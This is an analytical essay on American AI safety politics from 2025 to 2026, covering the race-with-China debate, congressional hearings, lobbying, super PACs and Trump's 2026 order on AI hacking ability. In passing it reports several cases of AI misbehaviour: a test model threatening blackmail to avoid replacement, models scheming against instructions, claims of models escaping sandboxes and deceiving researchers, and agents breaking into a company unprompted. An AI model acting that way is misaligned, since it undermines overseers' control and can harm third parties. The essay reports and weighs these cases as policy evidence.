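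Groups that worried about catastrophe were mostly pleased with the AI Action Plan. MacKenzie, in *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, wrote that it included several of his group's proposals to the administration, including biosecurity, control research and testing for national security risks. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on testing but noted that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. A year later, there had been some progress on more than half of its 103 recommendations, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. By then Trump had also signed an order on frontier models. The Congressional Research Service observed that some of its tasks were similar to those in the Biden order he had revoked.

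### Does racing China make a catastrophe more or less likely?

The plan's title came from an argument already popular in Congress. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, used the first recommendation in its annual report to call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Under the proposal, Congress would fund the program, the government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating.

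The case for racing China is that general AI might give its owner a lasting military and economic advantage, so a Chinese lead could itself be a catastrophe. If China will build the technology anyway, American restraint only changes who builds it first. A large American lead might even be good for safety, because a developer that is years ahead has time for some months of tests.

The counterargument is that both sides would cut corners, and that a system nobody can control is as dangerous to the country that built it as to its rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a model to show how the two arguments fit together. Two teams are racing, and each knows how far along the other is. Each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster if the team wins. A higher *s* slows the team down.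 The leader has a head start Δ, and *e* measures enmity, from 0 if a team does not mind the other winning to 1 if it considers the other's win as bad as a disaster.

The team in second place can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. A safe victory is worth 1 to it, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It will hold back only if

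*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, which is full safety. With a head start of 0.3 and complete enmity, *s* is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Either doubling the head start or halving the enmity lowers that chance to 40 percent.

The case for chip controls rests on the first of those changes, and the case for talks rests on the second. A Manhattan Project might not lengthen the lead, because a public crash program would give Beijing a reason to start its own. It would probably also increase the enmity. The model also rests on the assumption that extra time reduces the risk. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system would expect a high risk even from a leader with years to spare.

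In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang further objected that a rival that saw the United States close to superintelligence would sabotage the project rather than lose, either by cyberattack or by striking data centers. Schmidt, whose commission had in 2021 urged the country to win the AI competition, still wanted American leadership and strict chip controls, but no longer thought an open bid for a monopoly on superintelligence was safe.

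The Commission's report offered only thin evidence that China was racing to build general AI. The founder of DeepSeek had said that general AI was his company's goal, but that does not establish that the state had a crash program. Congress did not fund the Commission's project in 2025, and the White House left private companies to build frontier models. In November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to use AI in scientific research.

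### Superintelligence at the House Select Committee

On June 25, 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The title suggested an argument for racing China on AI. The same day, the committee's chair, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies.

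Two of the three witnesses also talked about losing control of AI. Mark Beall, who had co-written the Gladstone report, now worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He wanted the United States to win the ordinary race with China for commercial and military advantage, but he thought neither country could win a race to superintelligence if neither could control the result. Jack Clark of Anthropic expected extremely powerful systems by the end of 2026 and asked for tighter chip controls and more federal testing. Thomas Mahnken, who led the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, treated AI as part of a long strategic contest with China.

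Members of both parties took up the subject. Krishnamoorthi said that nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, before knowing it was safe, and that he was working on an "AGI Safety Act". Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of a system, leaving the whole world to deal with it as an independent actor. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that automates AI research.

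Clark cited a test that Anthropic had reported in May, in which its model Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at an invented company. The model read emails saying that an engineer was about to replace it, and others showing that the engineer was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Clark argued that nobody should want a system that occasionally tries blackmail to design its own successor. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use. But it gave members a concrete case of a model working against the people in charge of it, which no witness had been able to offer when Ted Cruz asked about Skynet in 2016.

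The committee could investigate but could not send bills to the House floor. Its members had come to study China, and several departed from the usual talking points. Still, their remarks are evidence about a handful of legislators who had chosen to serve on a committee about a foreign threat, not about the House as a whole.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On September 29, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, based on part of their 2023 framework. The bill would have set up a testing program in the Energy Department, whose laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in Biden's order.

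Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the department a model's code, training data, and weights, along with details of its architecture and training. Anyone who deployed a covered model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, which had been the maximum in Romney's bill.

The department would run classified tests and estimate how likely each system was to cause serious incidents. The sponsors' list of such incidents included loss of control, use as a weapon by adversaries, and "scheming", in which a system hides its aims from its operators. Romney's bill had not required tests for loss of control. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would also give the department about a year to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the plan would have to include options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization".

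The bill would have required developers to submit their models for testing, but it did not say that a model had to pass, so it was not a licensing law. If officials found a model dangerous, they would have had to ask Congress for the power to stop it or hope that the results embarrassed the company. Collecting the weights and code of every leading model in one federal program would also have created an attractive target for foreign spies, though the Energy Department has more experience than most agencies at keeping such secrets. The Senate did not vote on the bill in 2025.

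### The fight over state laws

With no federal law, the states were the most likely source of binding rules. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

Catastrophic risk was a minor theme in that fight. Senators talked far more about children, musicians and the rights of states. But people who expected rapid AI progress had a simple argument against the ban, that ten years was too long to stop states from acting. Amodei made this argument in the New York Times in June. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the budget bill without noticing the provision, said that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. No state yet had a law in force aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models, so on this subject the ban would mainly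 have blocked future laws, including one that New York's legislature passed in June.

Senators agreed less than the lopsided vote suggests. A compromise on a shorter ban had collapsed the day before, and once it was clear the ban would fail, even Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it.

Three weeks later, in the Action Plan, the White House proposed limiting federal AI money for states with burdensome rules, but said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws". Trump went further on December 11 in an order published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order begins with a reference to Biden's "attempt to paralyze this industry". In it, Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override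 them.

The draft was to exempt some state laws, including those on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI, but not laws on catastrophic risk. That left California's SB 53 unprotected, although the only state law Trump singled out was a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and later in December New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed her state's bill. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

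## 2023 to 2026: how advocacy groups lobby and brief officials

Several of the groups that fought the ban on state AI laws in 2025 had hardly spoken to Congress three years earlier. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, donors who feared an AI catastrophe had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade trying to persuade elite institutions to take it seriously. They spent much less of it telling lawmakers or voters plainly that AI might kill everyone.

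Some specialists thought bluntness would backfire. In the spring of 2023, an employee of the Center for AI Safety, writing as Orpheus, asked 10 to 20 people in AI policy about approaching congressional staff. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* recounts that most had never tried it and that one prominent specialist told Orpheus not to. Their main fear was that a clumsy or alarmist visitor would discredit everyone else. Orpheus went anyway, and in May and June had 50 to 70 meetings with staff, who were mostly curious and grateful for someone to answer basic questions.

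ControlAI, a nonprofit founded in Britain in October 2023, has made the fullest case for speaking directly about extinction risk. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue that governments seldom take bold positions on their own but follow legislators, the press and voters, so an international ban on superintelligence would need wide public awareness of extinction risk in particular. They think the main obstacle is that nobody has told people about the risk. Most of the lawmakers they met, across more than 300 meetings, had never had anyone explain it to them.

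Making officials and voters aware of the danger might not lead to a ban. Earlier warnings about superintelligence helped inspire the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and an official who learns how powerful superintelligence might be could decide that the United States must build it first. Voters may also believe in the danger without caring much about it. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, behind jobs and human relationships.

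### Paying for an audience

To reach voters, the groups began paying online creators who already had an audience. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, according to the Inquirer. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of YouTube star Hank Green's science program, SciShow, and that episode drew 1.8 million views. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required experienced creators to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society.

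Being paid did not make Green agree. He told the Inquirer that he leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, though he took the other view seriously. The incentives on video platforms are a bigger worry. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about the experiment in which an Anthropic model threatened blackmail, but few people watched it. After he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on another detail in Anthropic's paper, it got 10 million views. Someone who remembers only that title will know little about how artificial the test was.

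Public opinion influences Congress mainly when people call and email their lawmakers. By April 2026, ControlAI had 180,000 email subscribers, and about 30,000 people had used its tools to send lawmakers more than 200,000 messages, or roughly seven each. With $50 million, it hopes to reach 2 million subscribers within a year. About 2 percent of subscribers currently act on an appeal, so at that size one appeal would prompt 40,000 people to act, or about 92 in each of the 435 House districts. An office would probably notice that many constituents in one week, but it hears from similar numbers on many other subjects. ControlAI therefore plans to concentrate on a few states.

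### What happens in a briefing

Advocates usually ask for the meetings. Orpheus sent a short mass email to technology staff and was surprised by how many replied. Most who replied were legislative assistants and correspondents, who rank below an office's legislative director and chief of staff. In all, the trip led to introductions to two members of Congress. ControlAI later met 18 members and more than 90 offices in five months, with about one employee in Washington.

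Political donations can help advocates meet more senior people in congressional offices. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an advocacy group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. When the group described the visitors as donors instead of constituents, senior people were available more than three times as often. Most AI safety advocates lacked that advantage, at least until the movement had super PACs.

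García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes ControlAI's method in Britain, where a briefing lasts about 45 minutes. She opens by handing over the 2023 extinction statement and letting the lawmaker read the signatures, which include those of prize-winning scientists and the heads of AI companies. If she said herself that AI might cause human extinction, she would have to prove it on the spot. She then explains that developers train these systems without fully understanding them. As evidence, she uses experiments by the testing group Apollo Research, in which models schemed against their instructions, and newspaper articles, which lawmakers often ask to keep.

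Advocacy groups also show politicians polls. ControlAI worked with the polling firm YouGov on a survey in which 87 percent of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Politicians can infer from such a result that supporting this requirement is unlikely to lose them votes. The result is weaker evidence of how many people would accept slower growth or higher prices in exchange, and ControlAI helped design the survey.

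Lawmakers often raise the same objections. Some suspect AI executives of exaggerating the risks to attract investors. García Martínez answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely and that employees have given up valuable shares to do the same. A staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop anything too dangerous.

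Leaflets shorten the argument further. *AI Safety Briefing*, a handout for meetings with American offices, begins with a "bottom line" that AI systems have already escaped secured environments and deceived researchers, and that no federal safety requirements exist. A busy aide can read that in a minute, but how alarming the incidents are depends on the test conditions, which short handouts tend to leave out first.

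A briefing should end with a request. In Britain, ControlAI asked lawmakers to sign a public statement, and one in three of the first 70 or so agreed. When Orpheus came to talk to American staff about licensing, they kept asking for a draft bill, but Orpheus had none. About one in ten offices was considering introducing AI legislation or helping to lead work on someone else's. Staff in the other offices were often worried about extinction and relieved that somebody else was working on it.

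### Charities, advocacy organizations and super PACs

American law sorts these groups by what they may do with their money.

| Legal form | Lobbying | Elections | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, or 501(c)(3) | Limited | May not support or oppose candidates | Can deduct gifts from their taxes |
| Advocacy organization, or 501(c)(4) | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Allowed, but not as the main activity | Cannot deduct gifts, and the group can usually keep their names private |
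| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Unlimited spending, but no gifts to candidates or coordination with them | Can give any amount, and the super PAC must report their names |

Many organizations use more than one legal form. The Center for AI Safety is a charity, so it has a separate Action Fund that can lobby freely. A charity's employees can still brief Congress as often as they like, because explaining a danger is not lobbying under tax law unless they also take a position on specific legislation. A super PAC's donor list may not show where its money originally came from, since a donor may be an advocacy organization that does not disclose its own donors.

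Lobbying disclosure has similar gaps. Federal law treats an employee as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their work time for a client on lobbying. A scientist who flies in for two days of meetings therefore does not have to file anything.

Even when someone files a lobbying report, the public learns little from it. In a typical report, Allegiance Strategies (2026), a consulting firm, disclosed $30,000 in income from the American Security Fund, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety and biosecurity, for April to June 2026. The filing names one lobbyist and both chambers of Congress. It lists about 25 bills, including one that would help the government track exported chips and several from 2023 that had expired 15 months before the quarter began. It does not show which members the lobbyist met, which of those bills came up or what the client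 wanted done about them.

According to Legis1, which tracks lobbying filings, Coefficient Giving's political arm, still called Open Philanthropy Action Fund, filed two reports for the same quarter. Each showed $110,000 paid to the Kyle House Group, a lobbying firm, and neither specified an area of interest.

### What the groups want

| Group | Main aim | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Federal testing and safety rules for frontier models | Lobbying in Congress and the states |
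| Future of Life Institute | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | Open letters, broad coalitions, grants to creators |
| ControlAI | An international ban on superintelligence | Briefings, messages from constituents, sponsored videos |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Testing, transparency and limits on chip exports | Registered lobbyists, detailed proposals to agencies |
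| Encode | State safety laws and protection of children | Youth organizing, state lobbying, court filings |
| AI Policy Network | Federal preparation for superintelligence | Lobbying and testimony, often on national security |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | An international halt | A popular book, draft treaties, briefings |
| AI Futures Project | Public understanding of how fast AI may advance | Forecasts, scenarios, testimony |

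Advocacy groups disagree most sharply over whether anyone can build superintelligence safely. MIRI thinks nobody can with present methods, and that a license or a published safety plan would therefore only give government approval to a disaster. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the level at which Biden's order had required only a report. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation put most of their effort into transparency and testing, which legislatures have been somewhat willing to pass. Licensing, the main demand of 2023, has fewer supporters on either side.

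Chip controls attract wider support because they serve different plans. Advocates who want the United States to stay ahead in AI can use them to slow China, while those who want a treaty need to know where the chips are to enforce it. The two groups would find it harder to work together if the United States had to choose between keeping its lead and offering China a deal.

The groups also disagree about allies. The Future of Life Institute has collected endorsements for a list of AI priorities from Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck, Bernie Sanders and labor unions. ControlAI counts it as a failure if its employees spend time on job losses or autonomous weapons, and says it does not support moratoriums on data centers. Miotti and colleagues fear that a broad coalition would settle for half measures, as they believe environmentalists did in opposing nuclear power. But a single-issue campaign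 needs a majority that cares about its issue, and the Seismic Foundation's ranking suggests that such a majority is far off.

ControlAI publishes its budget and meeting counts in more detail than most of these organizations do. It had fewer than 15 employees in 2025. With $50 million a year, it would hire about 18 people to brief Congress, and it estimates that it would have roughly a 10 percent chance of securing a ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI). With $500 million, it puts the chance at about 30 percent. According to a footnote, these probabilities came "mostly" from "gut feeling". A reader quoted in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* asked why the higher figure was 30 percent and not 3 percent or 0.3 percent. No comparable campaign has succeeded or failed, so donors have no good way to answer that question.

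As the safety groups professionalized, they adopted the methods of other lobbies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, has used Douglass Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, as a lobbyist, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION*. In Nebraska, Encode and the Secure AI Project hired lobbyists within days of each other, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. The Secure AI Project does not name its donors, though it wants AI companies to be more transparent. A spokesman said that the group supports legislators of both parties and that elected officials often approach it first.

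### The companies' lobbyists

More than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI at least once in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. The number grew by nearly 170 percent in three years, and the vast majority represented corporate interests. Public Citizen, a consumer group that favors regulation, counted anyone who mentioned AI in a single disclosure, so the total includes people who spent most of the year on other issues, such as taxes or drug prices. The total is therefore better evidence of how many industries sought to influence AI policy than of how much lobbying they did.

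In the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia and AMD lobbied on export controls, while Meta and Google lobbied on children's safety, copyright and chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 on lobbying, up from $123,000 a year earlier. The older technology companies still spent the most overall. Catastrophic risk is one issue among many for most of these lobbyists, though a rule on frontier models would affect several of their clients.

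The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has opposed the safety movement more openly than any other investor. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called this "a form of murder". The firm also argues that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate its development, to spare start-ups the cost of compliance. IBM made a similar proposal in 2023, and neither approach would cover a model that causes harm before release.

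Industry lobbying may have worked best by encouraging doubt. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu said that frontier models had left him "freaked out". By 2024, when he was helping to lead the House task force, he wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Jay Obernolte, his Republican counterpart, said he thought more of their colleagues were questioning whether advanced models were so dangerous. Lieu's question was fair, though, and a lawmaker could have reached it without a lobbyist's help.

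### Leading the Future against Public First

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. It backs candidates of both parties who support a "national regulatory framework" for AI, which NOTUS described as an industry euphemism for blocking state laws. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Sludge (2026) reported that Meta planned to put $65 million into its own super PACs.

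Public First opposes it. Carson started the group with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, and Anthropic pledged the group $20 million in February 2026. This made the fight over AI risk partly one between two AI companies, or at least their executives. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that works on fairness and accountability, told the Inquirer that the money had polarized the field and drawn attention away from civil rights.

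Both sides spent most heavily on Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had co-written the state's law on frontier models and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Bores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis of federal election records for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher. He said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". That may be true, but it also showed other state legislators that writing such a law could hurt them politically.

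At that point, the safety side's super PACs had spent nearly $28 million and the industry's had spent $22 million, Fortune (2026) reported. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, thought it was too early to call either strategy a success. By the summer, nearly all of the candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, as had all of Public First's except Bores, though groups can easily build such records by backing candidates who were already favored to win.

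Voters could not always tell what the advertisements were for. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat. One praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Winning with the help of such ads does not give a candidate a mandate from voters on AI, whichever side paid for them.

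By late October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and reported having $34 million left. The Intercept found that 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. It also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleged that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

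In the November midterms, the AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they had backed also lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the campaign against regulation. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) put combined spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million, including $170 million from crypto. Most of what the two industries spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost.

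Public First reads too much into the results. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost regardless of what the super PACs did. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that data centers were the AI issue that moved voters, and a vote against a data center because of electricity bills does not express a view about loss of control. Still, the results probably weakened the industry's power to frighten legislators, which is a large part of what it gets for its super PAC spending.

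### Can anyone show that briefings work?

The best-documented American case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a tiny nonprofit, published in April 2025. In it, companies automate AI research and, in one of two endings, lose control of the resulting AI. Its lead writer was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The following month Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Asked about a pause, Vance said he did not know whether the United States could risk one if China kept going. Two months later the White House still titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". In September 2026 Kokotajlo told senators that he saw about a 50 percent chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

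ControlAI can document more results abroad than in the United States. More than 110 British lawmakers have publicly signed its statement. The group counts a lawmaker's speech or article as a result only if it came after a briefing and mentions extinction or superintelligence, and by April 2026 it had 21 such cases in Britain. In Canada, one employee without policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers. Parliamentary hearings followed, and three of the group's people testified. This is better evidence than most advocates offer, but lawmakers who accept a meeting about extinction may already be worried and might have spoken anyway.

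In the United States, ControlAI reports giving more than 100 briefings to members and staff since mid-2025, but doesn't tie any of them to a bill. The overlap between Trump's AI Action Plan and the proposals of Americans for Responsible Innovation is also weak evidence of influence, since other groups had suggested similar ones. Gladstone's briefings led to a contract, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was on the program for a private Senate briefing that Bernie Sanders called for September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Both are good evidence of access. Orpheus was candid about the difference between access and influence, and guessed that most of the value of the 2023 trip came from finding about four staff members who cared a great deal and could help with a bill.

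Academic research gives both sides reason to be modest in their claims about lobbying's influence. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of how companies influence regulation. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials discuss, and 13 described direct advocacy. The interviews show what these experts believe happens but do not measure its effect. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington over four years. Policy stayed the same on most of them, and the side with more money was only slightly more likely to win.

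Groups that want Congress to do nothing have an easier job than groups that want it to act, and AI fits this pattern well. Safety groups have not won a federal law on frontier models. The industry, despite its thousands of lobbyists, failed twice in 2025 to get Congress to override state laws.

Researchers could measure whether briefings change what members of Congress say about AI. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, zroe1 used an Anthropic model to research every member's position on AI for a few hundred dollars, but warned that such summaries are subjective and that politicians change their minds. ControlAI says that with enough money it could meet every member within three to six months. If it approached members in random order, a researcher could compare the speeches of those already approached with the speeches of those still waiting. This would cost almost nothing extra and would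 give researchers an estimate of the effect, so they wouldn't have to rely on gut feeling.

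## January to August 2026: government testing returns

At the start of 2026, a company could release a frontier model without telling any federal agency, and the White House considered this a success. The administration was also on poor terms with Anthropic, one of the leading developers. In February, the Department of War designated the company a supply chain risk, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

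In April Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model but declined to release it publicly because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo's *The government boot is coming down on AI*. Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, could reportedly find "zero-day" vulnerabilities and write working code to exploit them. These are flaws that a program's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Finding and exploiting them normally takes scarce experts, so a model that does both cheaply could help a criminal break into a hospital or help the hospital find its weak points first.

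Dario Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate had been partly a forecast about later models, but Mythos already existed, and Anthropic was giving up sales by withholding it. This made the company's warning harder to dismiss as advertising, although a product too dangerous to sell also attracts a lot of publicity.

*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Mythos partly inspired the first draft of an order on AI security. The final text names no model, but hacking is the only ability it directs agencies to measure, which fits Cameron's account.

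### The ceremony that Trump called off

It is hard to say which meetings with officials mattered. The best-known one planned before the order was an Oval Office event in late May, where AI executives were invited to watch Trump sign the draft. The White House canceled it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, campaigned overnight against the draft. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Sacks dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China.

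Some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", though the draft ruled out mandatory licensing. Disagreement inside the administration over how restrictive and mandatory the testing should be had delayed the order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Trump signed a text very similar to the draft on June 2. The clearest change cut the government's early access to a model from up to 90 days to up to 30.

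### What the June order does

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models", which it defines by hacking ability rather than size or cost. It gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create classified tests of that ability and choose a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

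The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company could ask whether a model it was building was covered, and if so give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The company and officials would then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get the model early and use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

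The order's 30-day period runs before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, although news reports often described it as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The order also set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. The White House launched it on July 14 under the name GOLD EAGLE. A 2015 law that was due to expire on September 30 protects participants when they share information, and a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" unless the law was renewed.

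Trump's order gives no agency the power to demand a model, block its release or punish a developer that doesn't take part. One clause states that nothing in its section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance, but a later section expressly preserves the powers officials already have under other laws. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought the "voluntarism" was a fiction and expected officials to use such orders to gain control over much more than security.

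### How it differs from the 2023 order

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Developers had to report, under the Defense Production Act | Developers choose whether to take part |
| Trigger | Mainly 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | A classified threshold for hacking ability |
| Risks | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, and evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
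| What the government gets | Information about training, security and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |

The new trigger in Trump's order addresses the main criticism of compute thresholds, because it covers even a small model if that model is good at hacking. But it is less predictable for developers, who can't test a model's hacking ability before the model exists and have to ask the government where the threshold is.

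The list of risks is shorter than in 2023, and shorter than the one Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI in 2025, which included biological and chemical weapons. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or one that deceived its developers, unless the model was also good at hacking. The order directs prosecutors to prioritize cases in which people use AI agents to steal data, but it has no provision for an agent that breaks in without instructions, as OpenAI's models did at the AI company Hugging Face in July.

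The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasted Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with the Trump administration's cooperation with industry. The contrast is formally fair, since Biden's order was compulsory. In practice, however, the Biden administration used its order to collect information, while the Trump administration would soon take two models off the market.

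### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12 Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans that quickly, so it shut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

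The department reportedly acted because another American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the guardrails and reach the models' full hacking abilities (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. If so, it's unclear why the department singled out Anthropic. Some observers connected the letter with the February dispute.

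Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation meant to keep exports away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. He did not rely on the June order. The department had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chip equipment to particular Chinese customers.

The law firm Mayer Brown identified two new steps in the department's argument. The department treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas an earlier rule had covered only the model's weights. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.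 A customer with employees in Canada sued on similar grounds.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. He said the decision followed an evaluation of the "diversion risks" they now presented, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

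### Did voluntary review become approval?

OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready that month, but limited the first release to a small group of customers at the administration's request. Sam Altman told employees that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. OpenAI described a less strict process, in which it shared customers' names with officials and they gave feedback. It called the arrangement voluntary but did not want it to become the "long-term default".

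Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that GPT-5.6 Sol, the top version, had not reached the "critical" level for hacking on OpenAI's own scale. In OpenAI's tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. The government was therefore asking for more caution than the company's own policy did.

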